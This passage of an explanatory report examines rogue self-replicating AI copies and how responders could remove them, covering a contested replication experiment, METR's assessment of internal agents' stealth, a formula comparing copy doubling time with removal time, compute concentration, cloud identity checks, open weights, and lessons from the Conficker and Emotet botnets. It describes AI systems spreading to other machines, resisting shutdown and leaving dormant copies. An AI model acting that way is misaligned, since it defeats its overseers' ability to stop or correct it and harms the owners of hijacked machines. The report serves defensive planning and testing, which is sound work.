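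Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer complained that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Saxton reports that Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound and say they do not yet have a full rogue replicator.

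A more important objection for responders, recorded in the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), is that the controlling model ran elsewhere. GLM-5.2 directed the spread, but the model it installed had only 8 billion parameters. If a real incident had that structure, responders could stop the spread by finding and shutting down the controlling model, which would need data-centre chips. That would stop working once the small models could direct themselves, which Zhou and Freeman expect soon.

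AI is also getting better at breaking into machines. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend.

### Copies inside the developer's own company

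The evidence is more reassuring about copies that stay on the developer's machines. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment of the kind Cotra fears. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents were notably weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering.

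METR assessed only agents that the companies used internally, not customer products. Its finding suggests that when such agents attack outsiders from the developer's own machines, as OpenAI's did in July, the developer could still expect to stop them once it started looking for them. But the finding is nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. A company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so the report is weaker evidence about the industry than about the four companies that stayed.

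### When removal outpaces copying

An epidemic shrinks if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. The same is true of copies of an AI. Suppose that their number doubles every d days when nobody interferes, and that a copy survives for T days on average before somebody removes it. New copies then appear at a rate of ln 2 / d per copy per day, and responders remove them at a rate of 1/T. The population shrinks if removal is faster, which means that

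T < d / ln 2, or about 1.44 × d.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of an AI running on household devices to take days to double. If the doubling time is three days, responders would have to find and remove each copy within about 4.3 days, on average, to stop the number from growing. Air and colleagues found that each replication onto a server took 30 to 60 minutes. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B went on to attack another machine, up to 9% of their attempts succeeded. At that rate, with one attempt per hour, the number of copies would double about every eight hours, and responders would have less than 12 hours, on average, to find and remove each one.

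That second figure is probably far too pessimistic about today's models, because it is based on an endless supply of easy targets. But detection is currently slow. Air and colleagues cite 10 days as the time organisations typically take to detect an intrusion. If the average copy also survived for 10 days, the population would shrink only if its doubling time without shutdowns were at least a week.

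A copy of the AI leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and heavy use of chips, but ordinary AI companies leave the same traces every day.

### How far a few companies could reach

AI computing power is highly concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks it, estimated in early 2026 that the AI chips sold so far had the combined power of over 15 million H100s. A few American companies, led by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, own well over half of that. Epoch surveyed about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025 and found that about 75% of their computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China.

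The United States and China could together reach about nine-tenths of the computing power in large clusters, but only if both cooperated. Their cooperation would make it much easier to stop a stolen copy of one of the largest models, which has to run in such a cluster. It would also partly answer the British government's objection that a national switch can't stop a model abroad, because such a model would usually be in one of those two countries.

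Concentration helps much less against smaller models. Suppose the biggest companies own two-thirds of all AI chips and remove every rogue copy from them. The other third would still be equivalent to 5 million H100s, enough to run 2.5 million copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Almost all of those chips are busy with other work, but if an AI could obtain one in a thousand, it could run 2,500 copies. The servers in the four-machine demonstration came from three smaller cloud companies, so a cut-off by the biggest companies would not have affected any of them.

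Smaller providers need to know who their customers are. Most cloud companies ask for an email address, a telephone number and a payment card. The large ones usually limit how many advanced chips a new customer can rent until staff approve more. Some smaller ones ask for less and accept cryptocurrency. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who train very large models.

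Rules aimed at training will not detect a rogue copy, because running a model takes so little computing. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two H100s running at full capacity for a year perform about 6 × 10^22, roughly 1,600 times less. A useful check would have to apply to anyone who rents even one powerful server, which would burden thousands of students and small businesses.

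Even an imperfect check can help if it takes time. If every new account needs a day of human review, an AI that rents its machines can't double its number of copies much faster than once a day unless it has prepared accounts in advance. By the formula above, responders would then have about 35 hours to find the average copy. The check wouldn't slow an AI that breaks into machines whose owners have already passed it.

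### What nobody can recall

Open-weight models limit every shutdown tool that depends on the developer. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, an open-weight model would have matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, between June and October. A developer's shutdown tools thus protect people from a given level of ability for less than a year before others can download a similarly capable model.

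To eradicate a runaway open-weight model, responders would have to remove a particular set of agents, along with their instructions, stored memory and stolen credentials. They could not remove every copy of the weights, because thousands of people hold the file legitimately. GLM-5.2, for example, spread through Anthropic's test network, but it is also the model Hugging Face used to investigate the attack in July. Somebody could start the model again the next day, but it would lack the earlier agents' knowledge and might have no tendency to misbehave.

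Publishing a model's weights also helps responders, because anyone can study the model before an incident, whereas outsiders have to wait for a closed model's developer to cooperate. Developers could help by testing models for self-replication before release and reporting the results. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reportedly tested its models for self-replication but did not publish the results.

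### Two networks of infected computers

For decades, people have been removing software that spreads by itself. Their record is the best guide to removing copies of an AI scattered across many countries, although none of that software could plan.

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft issued a fix for the flaw it exploited. The highest estimates put the number of infected machines at about 10 million. In early 2009 Microsoft, security firms, researchers and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, formed the Conficker Working Group. Each day the infected machines checked 250 new web addresses for instructions. The group worked out the addresses in advance and registered them before the worm's author could. When the author raised the number to 50,000 a day, spread over more than 100 national and other domains,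 the group persuaded the organisations running those domains to help block them.

This kept the author from making much use of the network. Cleaning the machines was much less successful. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million still infected, and no clear sign that countries with national clean-up campaigns had done better than others.

Emotet was a criminal business that infected computers and sold access to them to other gangs. The US Justice Department counted over 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. German investigators began working on the case in August 2018. On 27 January 2021, authorities from eight countries jointly took over the network's several hundred servers. They used the servers to send the infected machines a file that removed Emotet on 25 April. By mid-November, criminals were rebuilding the network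 using machines infected by another botnet, TrickBot.

| | Conficker | Emotet |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | about 10 million at the peak | over 1.6 million in about ten months |
| Main method | Blocking the addresses where machines sought orders | Seizing the servers that gave the orders |
| Time taken | A few months to contain, never fully removed | About two and a half years of investigation, then three months to clean up |
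| What survived or returned | Nearly 1 million infections after six years | A new network within ten months |

Both operations show that companies and governments in many countries can act together against spreading software, but their success depended heavily on the software needing orders. The million machines that still had Conficker did little harm because nobody could send them commands. A copy of an AI can decide for itself what to do next, so cutting its communications would stop it from coordinating with other copies but wouldn't stop it from acting.

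Surviving copies would therefore matter much more. If responders remove all but a share s of the copies and then stop, the population recovers after log2(1/s) doublings. After a 90% removal, which took six years with Conficker, recovery takes 3.3 doublings. After a 99.9% removal it takes ten, which is a month if copies double every three days. Responders would need to keep removing copies or fix the flaws that let them spread, as owners of Windows machines could do by installing Microsoft's update.

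An AI is much easier to spot than a worm, at least for now. The Conficker worm was smaller than a photograph, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is over 100,000 times larger and needs chips that few computers have. Defenders lose much of that advantage on TV boxes, because the owners rarely update them, never look at what they are running, and wouldn't know whom to call.

### Tests that would narrow the disagreement

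Most replication tests so far stop when a new copy answers its first question. None measures how long copies last while people try to remove them. Surviving removal is the skill AISI found weakest, and it matters most to responders. Researchers could test it by building a closed network with imitation cloud companies, banks and household devices, then releasing a model into it with instructions to survive. A team of defenders would try to remove the model using only the information they would have in a real incident. The test would measure both d and T, so it would show directly whether the population of copies shrinks.

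The defenders should declare victory only when they think every copy is gone. The researchers should then leave the network running for a month to see whether any copies return. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI could install dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when people relax. If the defenders clear the network in most trials and nothing returns, copies on outside machines are a serious but manageable problem for models as capable as the one tested. If copies often return, governments would have more reason to favour prevention and to treat any leak of model weights as an emergency.

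Testing whether real companies would cooperate requires going beyond a closed network. Developers could place harmless programs that imitate a rogue copy with 20 volunteer cloud companies, including small ones, in a dozen countries. A response team that knows how the programs behave but not where they are would have to find them, reach someone at each company on a weekend and persuade that person to suspend the account. The most useful result would be learning which companies can't be reached, because an AI could find them too.
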